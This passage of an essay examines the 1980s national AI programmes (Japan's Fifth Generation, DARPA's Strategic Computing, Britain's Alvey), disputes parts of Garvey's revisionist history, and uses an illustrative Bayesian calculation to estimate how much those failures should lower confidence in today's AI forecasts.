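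Large commitments can also influence the next forecast. Garvey cites the robotics researcher Hans Moravec on how AI laboratories lost DARPA's trust in the early 1970s. The laboratories' first promises had been far too optimistic, but they felt unable to promise less when they next asked for money, so each proposal went further than the last. A company that needs rapid growth to pay for its data centres may face similar pressure. Private investors can check a company by refusing to put in more money, but those who have already invested have a reason to want the optimistic forecasts to continue.

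### Garvey's case against the usual account

Whether the 1980s are a warning about today's confidence depends on what failed then. When the Japanese project ended, Tech Monitor reported that MITI had spent ten years and $400 million on it and had admitted missing its goal of building computers that reason as people do. This became the usual account outside Japan.

Garvey disputes that the project was an economic threat, because it did not plan any commercial products. His 2019 article in the Pacific Historical Review, *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation*, describes it as the first large national AI project free from both military influence and the profit motive. It was open to foreigners and aimed at public goods, but Garvey says that American experts presented it as a threat and policymakers around the developed world believed them. American experts later remembered it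 as a failure. Garvey's *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020) draws lessons from the episode for the competition between the United States and China. Evan Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* also uses the project to explore other paths that AI might have taken.

Garvey complains that nobody held the Western programmes to the same standard. He quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who considered the programme "already a success" because "We've got the money". This is a fair criticism of DARPA, which never published an assessment against its 1983 plan. It is less fair to Britain, where the government paid academics to follow Alvey for years and they reached a downbeat conclusion. Garvey also writes that Strategic Computing inspired ESPRIT, but European companies had submitted their proposal in May 1982, before DARPA had a plan.

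Garvey is right that the commercial threat was exaggerated, so judging the project by sales is a mistake. But MITI was an industry ministry that hoped Japanese companies would benefit, and its planners set targets for translation, dictation and understanding pictures. ICOT missed those targets, whatever its motives. Garvey's revision makes the project look better as public research, but it doesn't make the 1981 forecast more accurate.

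### How much the record should lower confidence

In 2016, Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* examined the common argument that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because people have repeatedly expected too much of AI. The broadest evidence for this argument comes from Armstrong and Sotala, who collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. These findings are a good reason to distrust exact dates, including late ones, since AI also won a gold medal in mathematics sooner than forecasters expected.

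The three national programmes were too closely connected to count as three more independent failures. Feigenbaum's expert systems encouraged the planners in Tokyo, and his warnings helped DARPA get its funding. Kowalski's ideas shaped the Japanese plan while he was lobbying for AI research in Britain. Six British observers went to the Tokyo conference and came home wanting a programme of their own. Körner and colleagues also credit the Japanese project with prompting MCC and a European centre that built Prolog machines.

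Most importantly, all three programmes relied on hand-written rules for much of their AI. Once that method had produced disappointing results in one country, it was likely to do the same in the others. Although the programmes differed in their management and hardware, they were much closer to one failed forecast than to three.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence, can show how much this matters, here with illustrative numbers. Suppose that institutions making large forecasts about AI are either fairly reliable, with 60% of their forecasts coming true on time, or unreliable, with only 20% doing so. If both are equally likely at the start, a new forecast has a 40% chance of coming true on time.

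An unreliable institution misses 80% of the time and a reliable one 40%, so each independent miss doubles the odds that institutions are unreliable:

- After one miss, the odds are 2 to 1, and the chance that they are reliable is 1/3. A new forecast then has a chance of 1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 20%, or 33%.
- After three independent misses, the odds are 8 to 1, and the chance that they are reliable is 1/9. A new forecast then has a chance of 1/9 × 60% + 8/9 × 20%, or 24%.

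This assumes that today's AI companies are exactly as reliable as the planners of the 1980s. If the 1980s record only has some chance of applying to them, and is otherwise uninformative, the result moves back towards 40%.

| Chance that the 1980s record applies today | New forecast comes true, if the programmes count as one miss | New forecast comes true, if they count as three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
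| 50% | 37% | 32% |
| 100% | 33% | 24% |

The programmes were connected, which supports using the middle column. The two periods differ enough that the bottom row is too harsh. With these numbers, the 1980s should lower today's confidence by a few percentage points.

Direct evidence about today's AI can easily outweigh the 1980s record. Suppose that record lowers the forecast's starting chance of coming true from 40% to 37%. Suppose also that the recent proofs, test scores and sales, taken together, are three times as likely if the forecast will come true as if it won't. The chance then rises to 63%, compared with 67% without the 1980s record.

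Optimists can make the same mistake as people who count three failures in the 1980s. The proofs, the test scores and the sales all come from the same few companies and the same kind of model, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Someone who treated them as independent, with each one tripling the odds, would go from 37% to 94%, and a good deal of that increase would come from counting one success three times.
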